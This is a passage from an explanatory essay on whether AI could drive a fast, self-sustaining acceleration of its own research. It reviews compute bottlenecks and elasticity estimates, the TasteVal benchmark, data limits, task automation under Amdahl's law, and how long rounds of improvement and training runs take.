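Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a large amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

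F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is total research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then raises labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, effort rises from 1 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5·√100)², or about 30.

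| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

A σ of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI have used it to argue that a software explosion would end early. The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a weight of two-thirds for OpenAI, which would lower the ceiling at a σ of 0.7 from 5 to about 2.6.

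Whitfill and Wu work out how σ affects the basic model, assuming that better software adds AI researchers but not experiments. If σ is above 1, the loop runs away under the usual condition, λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, labour is weighted by its share, so the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β. This is why Ho and Whitfill cut r to about a third. If σ is below 1, the loop runs away only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find over time. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

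Progress can still be fast at first, even with a ceiling. Suppose unlimited labour makes research five times as effective, cutting the first doubling of software from 4.5 months to about four weeks. If β is 1, close to the value Chan and colleagues use, each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before. The company gets three doublings in just over six months, instead of more than thirteen, but the fourth takes seven months. Without more chips, its software would by then be improving more slowly than before automation.

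### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between people and compute from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for people will use much more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

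They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts come from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took some wages from company accounts and pieced together the rest from job postings and similar sources. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company probably had. Their crudest figure is research compute, which they set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

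Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies began using much more of it per employee. Treating raw compute as the input therefore gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes.

In a second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without it. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

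| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the critical threshold.

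The estimates for near-frontier experiments are less certain than they look. Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, so the data contain no years in which that number varies. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

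### Whether experiments must keep up with the largest models

The two versions differ on what happens when AI makes its own software more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so even a σ well below 1 need not stop the loop.

More efficient algorithms won't let a company run more experiments if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a company trains its best model with 1,000 units of compute and has 300 more for research. If an experiment needs 10 units to reveal anything about a model of that size, the company can run 30. Someone then finds an algorithm that makes training twice as efficient, and the company uses it to train a more capable model, still with 1,000 units. Testing an idea at a scale relevant to the new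 model still takes 10 units, because the algorithm reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor. The company can still run only 30 experiments.

The company could instead stop improving its largest model for a while and use the freed computing power to run more experiments. It would then have more AI researchers and more results, but the researchers would not get smarter until it trained a better model.

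Davidson doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments, since they might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller ones. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection but a weaker one against milder versions, because some measured progress came from the growth of training runs itself and could have hidden a slowdown.

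His other replies concern economists' estimates of σ elsewhere, which run from about 0.45 to 0.87. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. Longer studies also tend to find values nearer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, which fast-thinking AI might do in weeks. The studies also don't cover workers who become smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

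Plentiful labour could also save compute directly. AI researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as it looked hopeless, and speed up the code it runs on. They could also switch to ways of improving AI that need fewer large experiments, such as better tools for existing models. Davidson judges from examples like these that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1.

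He thinks the difference between a σ of 1 and a σ of 0.83 matters little until labour has grown well over a thousandfold. Under the formula, it seems to matter somewhat earlier, because a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 32-fold at a σ of 1 but only 10-fold at 0.83.

Taking compute bottlenecks into account, Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is about five years of progress at the recent pace. He therefore considers it a real possibility that this progress will take only months, but that is not his central estimate.

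### What small experiments can find

Experiments with small models do not always show how valuable a new method will be. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the main design for language models before it. At an easy performance target, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient. At a harder target, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. They extrapolated that it would be about 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute budgets.

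A researcher with only small models would still have chosen the transformer, but would have greatly underrated it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse at small scale but better at large scale, and such a researcher would discard them. Apart from the transformer, most changes they tested helped about equally at every scale, so small experiments can find them. But together those changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

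*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives more reason to think that AI could keep improving itself with limited compute. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a strict limit, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2. But that half may not have produced half of the gains, since a few changes account for most of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

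Barnett found that the compute used for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year. Companies may have used more because they had more. But if the rise happened because ideas became harder to test, then after another three years' worth of progress each such innovation would need eight times as much compute, and a company with a fixed number of chips would have to offset the increase some other way.

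Past progress may also make scale look more necessary than it is. Companies kept getting more chips, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

### TasteVal

Of the replies, better choice of experiments is the one that has now been measured directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight open-ended AI research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and carries them out. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip.

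Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best score became the standard. An AI that matches that score with half the computing time has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

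The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If the recent rate continued and also held for research at AI companies, better choice of experiments would be worth 16 times as many chips after a year. That gain would far exceed the growth of the actual chip stock and would answer much of the compute objection.

But the same runs show a much slower trend when measured by the quality of the final result. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The time AI needs to reach a result that an expert could reach is falling rapidly, but its ability to surpass that result is improving much more slowly.

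The tasks are also easier to learn from than most research at an AI company. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and everything runs on one chip, so the results don't show how well AI would choose among experiments that need thousands of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, and their results might have fallen just as much.

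TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test the skill of choosing one. Anthropic tests a related skill with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the AI solutions for novelty. Neither these nor the experts' solutions contained a major component missing from the published literature. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something as important as the transformer, so this result is weak evidence about whether AI could.

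Two other results bear on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes zero. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of experiments, since a company can skip experiments whose results it can predict. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

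Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much less.

Forecasts are nonetheless sensitive to the TasteVal trend. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's other inputs, the share of runs in which better research taste alone sustains acceleration rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

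Jaffe and Sherburn also apply the trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, under which the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Choosing experiments better would raise effective experimental compute by about 15% per point, with a range of roughly 8% to 22%. That gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments, so more capable AI researchers have to supply the rest. In a fully automated company, Jaffe and Sherburn find that the two gains together sustain the loop if one more ECI point is worth at least about 21% more AI researchers. Most of Cunningham and colleagues' range of 15–30% is high enough. If a third of research spending still goes to people, only the upper half of the range is high enough, and if experiments then take more than about 30% of spending, none of it is.

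### Where the data come from

A company with enough chips could still run short of training data. The shortage is less serious in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. AI can write many problems, try to solve them, keep the solutions that pass a check, and use them to train the next model. Checking is easier still in games, because the rules determine who won. The program AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself.

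Many other skills depend on feedback from the real world. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, sceptics point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because developers can learn only as fast as they can safely test on real roads. Feedback can be even slower in medicine, where finding out whether a drug slows ageing might take 60 years.

A training run produces a clear score, but it takes much longer to find out whether a company chose the right research agenda or organised its computing clusters well. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that data will therefore slow AI's self-improvement from the start. Much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed would expect AI companies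 to need months of recordings before they could begin, and more time to learn how to use them. Such delays could add several years to takeoff.

TasteVal is some evidence against Reed's view, at least for designing experiments. Models became much better at this within a year, possibly as a by-product of general training. TasteVal doesn't measure how well models coordinate dozens of research projects or run a cluster, which Reed also has in mind.

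To get around the shortage, companies pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for data and, by some guesses, use about 20% of their compute to generate more. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says this work depends on scarce human experts. For example, building an environment that trains a model to resist malicious instructions requires people who are very good at writing such instructions.

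How much this matters for the loop depends on where past software progress came from. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if most of that progress turned out to come from better data. Patel and Han found that data mattered more than model design, but Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion because he thinks AI could take over the work on data too. Which view is right may depend on the type of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text gives a one-time boost, but that AI could keep helping to design new exercises for later training.

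Davidson expects a better learning method to remove most of the constraint. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving company Waymo needed. If automated research found a method that efficient, AI could learn mostly in digital environments and need only a little real-world data for each new field. Human learning is evidence that such efficiency is possible, but not that automated researchers would find the method within months. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new paradigms.

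Without such a method, a speed-up that begins in coding and AI research could stay narrow for some time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then far surpass people at optimising training code within months, but take years to surpass the best lawyers, managers or laboratory biologists.

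## What the tasks AI cannot yet do imply for speed

An AI that excels at only some kinds of work would leave part of AI research to people, and that part limits how fast the whole can go. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. It is the reason that research goes at most ten times as fast once AI does 90% of the work, and the speed-up is smaller if AI needs some time for its share:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed if AI takes a tenth of the time people took | Speed if AI takes no time |
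|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

The speed of AI matters much more once people do very little of the work. Suppose people work at their usual pace and AI can't proceed while they do their part. If they still do half of the work, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of research. If they do only 1% of it, faster AI can speed up research by as much as 100 times.

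### A slow start and a fast finish

Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the work each year for ten years, and does it in a tenth of the time. Research is then 1.1 times as fast after one year, 1.8 times as fast after five and ten times as fast after ten. The tenth year alone produces about seven years' worth of research at the old pace, slightly more than the first five years combined.

This is the main argument for a continuous takeoff. In the example, automation advances at a steady rate, and the pace of research climbs without a jump. But by the same arithmetic, if AI learns to do the last tenth of the work in two months instead of a year, the pace of research nearly doubles in those two months.

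The last tasks could also take much longer to automate than the others, since they are presumably the hardest. If automation stalled at 95% of the work, research would stay about seven times as fast as before. It would not keep accelerating, but ten years' worth of research would still get done every seventeen months.

All of this assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose instead that a tenth of the staff spend all their time setting the research agenda, and nobody else can do it. Automating everything else would then free the other nine-tenths without speeding up that work. Real companies probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so the tenfold limit could be too high.

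In their 2025 note on acceleration, Davidson and colleagues separate how suddenly AI takes over the research from whether progress accelerates afterwards. The tasks AI cannot yet do mainly affect the first, while r, the returns to research, affects the second. Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree about whether takeoff lasts months or years, because one expects AI to take over the research slowly.

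### Two conditions for a self-sustaining loop

The basic model treats research labour as a single quantity, so it can't represent tasks that only people can do. It also implies that enough mediocre researchers could always replace a brilliant one, which is the problem raised earlier with counting AI researchers. Tadepalli instead models AI research as a range of tasks, only some of which AI can do.

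In this model, σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people achieve alone. With σ = 0, every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the familiar tenfold limit at 90%. With σ = 0.5 the limit is 100-fold, and with Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 it is about 370-fold. The limit rises because a company can do more of the cheap tasks to save on the scarce ones, for instance by running many quick tests where it used to rely on one researcher's judgement.

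AI labour is limited too. A company with 5,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 45,000 more can increase its research effort at most tenfold, and it reaches that limit once AI can do 90% of the tasks. Automating the last 10% adds nothing until the company can run more AI. If it can run 20 million AI researchers, the central estimate by Chan and colleagues, the limit is about 4,000-fold and the last tasks matter a great deal.

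A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

- **Efficiency returns** are the growth rate of AI's research output per unit of compute, divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is r, applied to the cost of running AI.
- **Capability returns** are the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

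If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads the same AI workforce over more and more tasks, and a workforce that has stopped growing cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

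The loop would eventually slow down, but AI could be far beyond human researchers by then, so the long run may not matter for takeoff. While AI labour is abundant, research effort depends mostly on how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks. A company that could already run millions of AI researchers might therefore accelerate for a long time even with efficiency returns below 1.

### From task lengths to a share of tasks

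Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of research tasks to check against what AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the share from time horizons. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The estimate weights each task by its length, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

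The last step is to assume that long tasks thin out at a regular rate, which statisticians call a Pareto tail. The human-only share of the work is then proportional to

h^(−k)

where h is the time horizon and k measures how quickly long tasks become rare. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then cuts the human-only share to 2^(−1.31), or about 40% of what it was, so AI takes over 60% of the remaining work each time.

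METR's data put the doubling time of the horizon at 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural-logarithm units. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more training compute for the rest. Research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grew at 0.86 a year. Together these give:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The value of k is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. If the fit includes all tasks over one hour, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work.

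The method also gives implausible results when used to estimate how much AI can do now. In METR's sample, tasks longer than eight hours make up 37% of the hours. If we extend the fitted curve from there, an AI with a 40-hour horizon could do about 95% of the work. That seems too high given OpenAI's finding that researchers had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR's tasks are automatically scored, have a clear scope and need little outside context, so they probably understate how much of research is hard to hand over. This matters less for Tadepalli's conditions, which depend only on how fast the share of work AI can do changes, but real research could also have a much thicker tail of long tasks.

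Even so, capability returns stay above 1 under either of two fairly pessimistic assumptions. With k at 0.52 and everything else unchanged, they are about 1.4. With σ at zero, which means abundant tasks can't make up for scarce ones at all, they are about 1.35. They fall to about 0.5 only when both assumptions hold.

### Why efficiency decides the result

Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. The central estimate is the 1.07 reported earlier. Tadepalli then draws all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times:

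| Quantity | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerates by itself in 49% of the draws. In 37% only efficiency falls short, in 7% only capability does, and in the remaining 7% both do. Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which is too noisy and too old to support a precise figure.

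Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, partly because the published estimates disagree so much. The range for efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02 a year. With staff growth at 0.86, the low end gives returns of about 0.5 and the high end about 2.3. The loop sustains itself in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

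Capability returns are usually so far above 1 that raising or lowering them changes nothing. Learning k exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, and learning the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24%. The rest of the uncertainty comes from how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs.

These percentages also depend on the ranges. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to research, the plausible range for k should extend further down, and the 2% figure would understate how much capability matters. Still, the result shows that whether the loop sustains itself may depend mostly on how quickly AI of a given ability gets cheaper to run, which people could miss if they watch only time horizons.

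As with r, a return slightly above 1 produces nearly steady growth. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the pace of progress by only about 5%, compared with 100% at a return of 2.

The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a chip shortage would stop the loop. Tadepalli does adjust for experiments at the top of the range for research effort, which raises the growth of research effort to about 1.15 a year. At that value, efficiency returns drop to 0.8.

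The model also leaves out AI that surpasses the best people. If AI became far better than any human at choosing experiments, this would count in the model as an efficiency gain on a task AI could already do. But the efficiency data track the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, so they would mostly miss such a gain. The model also never reaches full automation, because some human-only share always remains, so it describes the approach to full automation but not what follows.

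### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from automatability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it needs no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Automatability means that AI, on its own and at the same cost, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. They use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

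These distinctions matter because neither full automation nor accelerating progress guarantees the other. Progress at a fully automated company could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, although Good moved straight from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion. A company could also meet the condition for acceleration while people still did part of the research.

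Their framework is a diagram in which an arrow connects each input to what it helps to produce. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength, as in the three-part product behind Naam's estimate. When there are several loops, their strengths add up. In the simplest version, progress accelerates if

(existing software → new improvements) + (software → AI capability) × (AI capability → new improvements) > 1

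The first term is usually below 1 because earlier discoveries make later ones harder. The second term is the loop through AI. Tasks that AI cannot do weaken the loop's last arrow, and the arrows can change as AI improves. In the earlier example of two equally costly training steps, AI speeds up only one. At first, a 1% gain in that step's efficiency improves overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the step is nine times as efficient, another 1% gain improves overall efficiency by only 0.1%.

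Adding up loops is consistent with Tadepalli's claim that the slower condition decides, because Cunningham and colleagues measure the arrows as they are now, while Tadepalli works out where they end up. A strong loop can make up for a weak one today, but each further gain is worth less as the strong loop's output becomes plentiful.

On generous assumptions, one more ECI point raises research effort by about 9% with current systems. The threshold is 15%, so they are somewhat over halfway there.

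The share of research work still done by people helps explain why that gap could close. If research speed depended only on this share, a 15% gain in speed would require cutting it by about 13%. A model one point better would then have to take over 6.5 percentage points of the work at a company where people do half of it, but only 1.3 percentage points where they do a tenth. The threshold therefore gets easier to reach as automation advances, unless the remaining tasks get harder to automate just as quickly.

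The history of AI fits this pattern so far. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration but could enter one soon.

Other feedback loops could supply part of the missing strength. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, as the staff reports imply, these economic loops would have to add 0.44 for progress to accelerate. But a company has to wait for the chips, so an acceleration that needed this help would probably not be over in months.

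### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the whole economy. In the model, research in one sector raises productivity in others, and extra output pays for more research and chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

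Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating research on computer hardware has especially large effects because returns to that research have diminished much more slowly than in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

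By Amdahl's law, if 13% of the work took no time, the whole would speed up by only 15%. The model's result is so different partly because its gains compound through investment, and partly because it sets σ at 1. Plentiful AI labour in a few tasks can then make up for scarce human labour in all the others, so no task becomes a strict bottleneck.

Davidson and colleagues don't think the real economy works that way. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth slows. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts much more weight on bottlenecks. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links, which delays the large gains.

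The two views differ mainly on how quickly the weak links disappear. Davidson and his co-authors show that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, because people can then concentrate their limited time on a shrinking share of the work.

Tadepalli's capability condition suggests how fast AI must take over the remaining human work to overcome bottlenecks within AI research. At the recent pace of software progress, the human-only share has to shrink by about 28% a year if σ is 0.61, or by 58% if σ is zero. Based on METR's tasks, better software alone shrinks it by an estimated 69% a year, which is fast enough in both cases. With the lower value of k, the estimate is 37%, which is fast enough only if σ is 0.61. Current trends therefore seem sufficient to overcome these bottlenecks, provided that AI learns to do the remaining human work about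 as readily as it has learned to do METR's tasks.

That would not settle how long takeoff lasts. In one simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The simulation ignores bottlenecks, and it relies on investment in chips and the rest of the economy, so it doesn't show how long the cognitive phase would last. Davidson and colleagues also warn that if the loops are only slightly stronger than they need to be, the same process could take many decades.

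## How short one round of improvement can become

In the basic model, each improvement to AI software immediately helps with the next. In practice, researchers have to think of an improvement, try it out, train a new model with it, test that model and put it to use. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and populations. Audio feedback also has a generation time. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. Steps that short are hard to hear, so a smooth equation describes the growth well enough. In AI development a step can take months, which changes how explosive the growth can be.

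### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord begins with smooth growth, dA/dt = f(A), where A is the quality of AI and f(A) is how fast it improves at that level. The time it takes to climb from a starting level to a higher one is

∫ dA / f(A)

Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if this total stays finite however high A gets. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, reaching level A takes 1 − 1/A units of time, so A reaches infinity after one unit. If f(A) is A · log A, the time grows like log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit. With time measured in years, an A that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one year, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite at every date.

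This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers it a narrow case, since some duplicated work or rising difficulty would easily prevent it. It is much more common when improvement comes in rounds.

If every round takes the same time, A can't reach infinity by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. A can still grow very quickly. If it starts at 1 and each round adds A², it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With six-month rounds, that takes two and a half years.

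Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on. A thousand rounds then take about seven and a half years, a million take about 14, and the total grows without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

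Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when both the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The condition on gains is easy to meet, since even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. Whether A reaches infinity in finite time therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds shrink.

But we can't infer much about a loop's speed from whether it meets both conditions. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds 1/n. If the first round takes a year, this loop takes about a century to reach infinity. The loop that reaches 3.3 million in two and a half years never reaches infinity.

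For the same reason, a shrinking doubling time is not evidence that AI progress is heading for infinity. If a three-month round makes software eight times as good, the doubling time is one month, even though each new system still takes three months. If the gain from each round keeps growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

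### A floor of three months

Ord illustrates shrinking rounds with an example based on work by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 version, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then one year, then half a year and so on, for a total of four years. The table repeats the example with a three-month minimum for each round.

| Computing speed | Shrinking rounds, no floor | Three-month floor | Every round takes two years |
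|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 45 months | 45 months | 8 years |
| 64 times | 47 months | 51 months | 12 years |
| 1,000 times | 48 months | 63 months | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 48 months | 93 months | 40 years |

The floor keeps speed from becoming infinite, but it changes nothing in the first 45 months. The thousandfold gain comes 15 months later than without a floor, and almost 15 years earlier than without AI researchers. From then on, speed grows 16-fold a year for as long as the doublings continue.

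The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), treated improvement as continuous rather than divided into rounds. It assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and would double every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Growth in the model became infinite at a date that depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy as much research capacity as the whole human field had, that date was 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it was 11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down near that date, but still thought at least hundredfold growth was very likely within the 11 years of the second case.

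A floor matters more in a takeoff that would otherwise be very fast. The next table uses the same equation, λ and β as the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues. In every row, the first AI workforce would take 4.5 months to double software quality, and research never stops. The rows differ only in how often the company replaces its AI researchers with the improved version.

| When the AI researchers get upgraded | Time until software is about 500 times as good |
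|---|---|
| Continuously | 10 months |
| After every doubling | 17 months |
| Every three months | 19 months |
| Every six months | 26 months |
| Every year | 37 months |
| Never | about 200 years |

A company that can upgrade only once a year takes about twice as long as one that upgrades every three months. It needs three upgrades instead of six because each one is much bigger. With a more realistic λ of 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the three fixed intervals give 22, 28 and 37 months. A minimum round length therefore prevents infinite growth in a finite time and makes a takeoff of a few months hard to achieve, but it still allows enormous gains within two or three years.

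Ord expects an explosion of this kind to go through phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress could settle into a much faster exponential, and it levels off when software approaches its limits.

### How long training takes

A round of improvement can't be much shorter than its slowest essential step, and one such step, training a leading model from scratch, takes a long time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

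Training time can't keep growing for long, because a run that starts later can use better methods and better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, estimated that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would lose to later, shorter ones. Epoch AI has since lowered the limit to about nine months, and expected companies to reach it around 2027. The limit comes from a simple trade-off. If a run has to finish by a certain date, starting earlier gives it more time but worse methods, and the best length in years is

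1 / g

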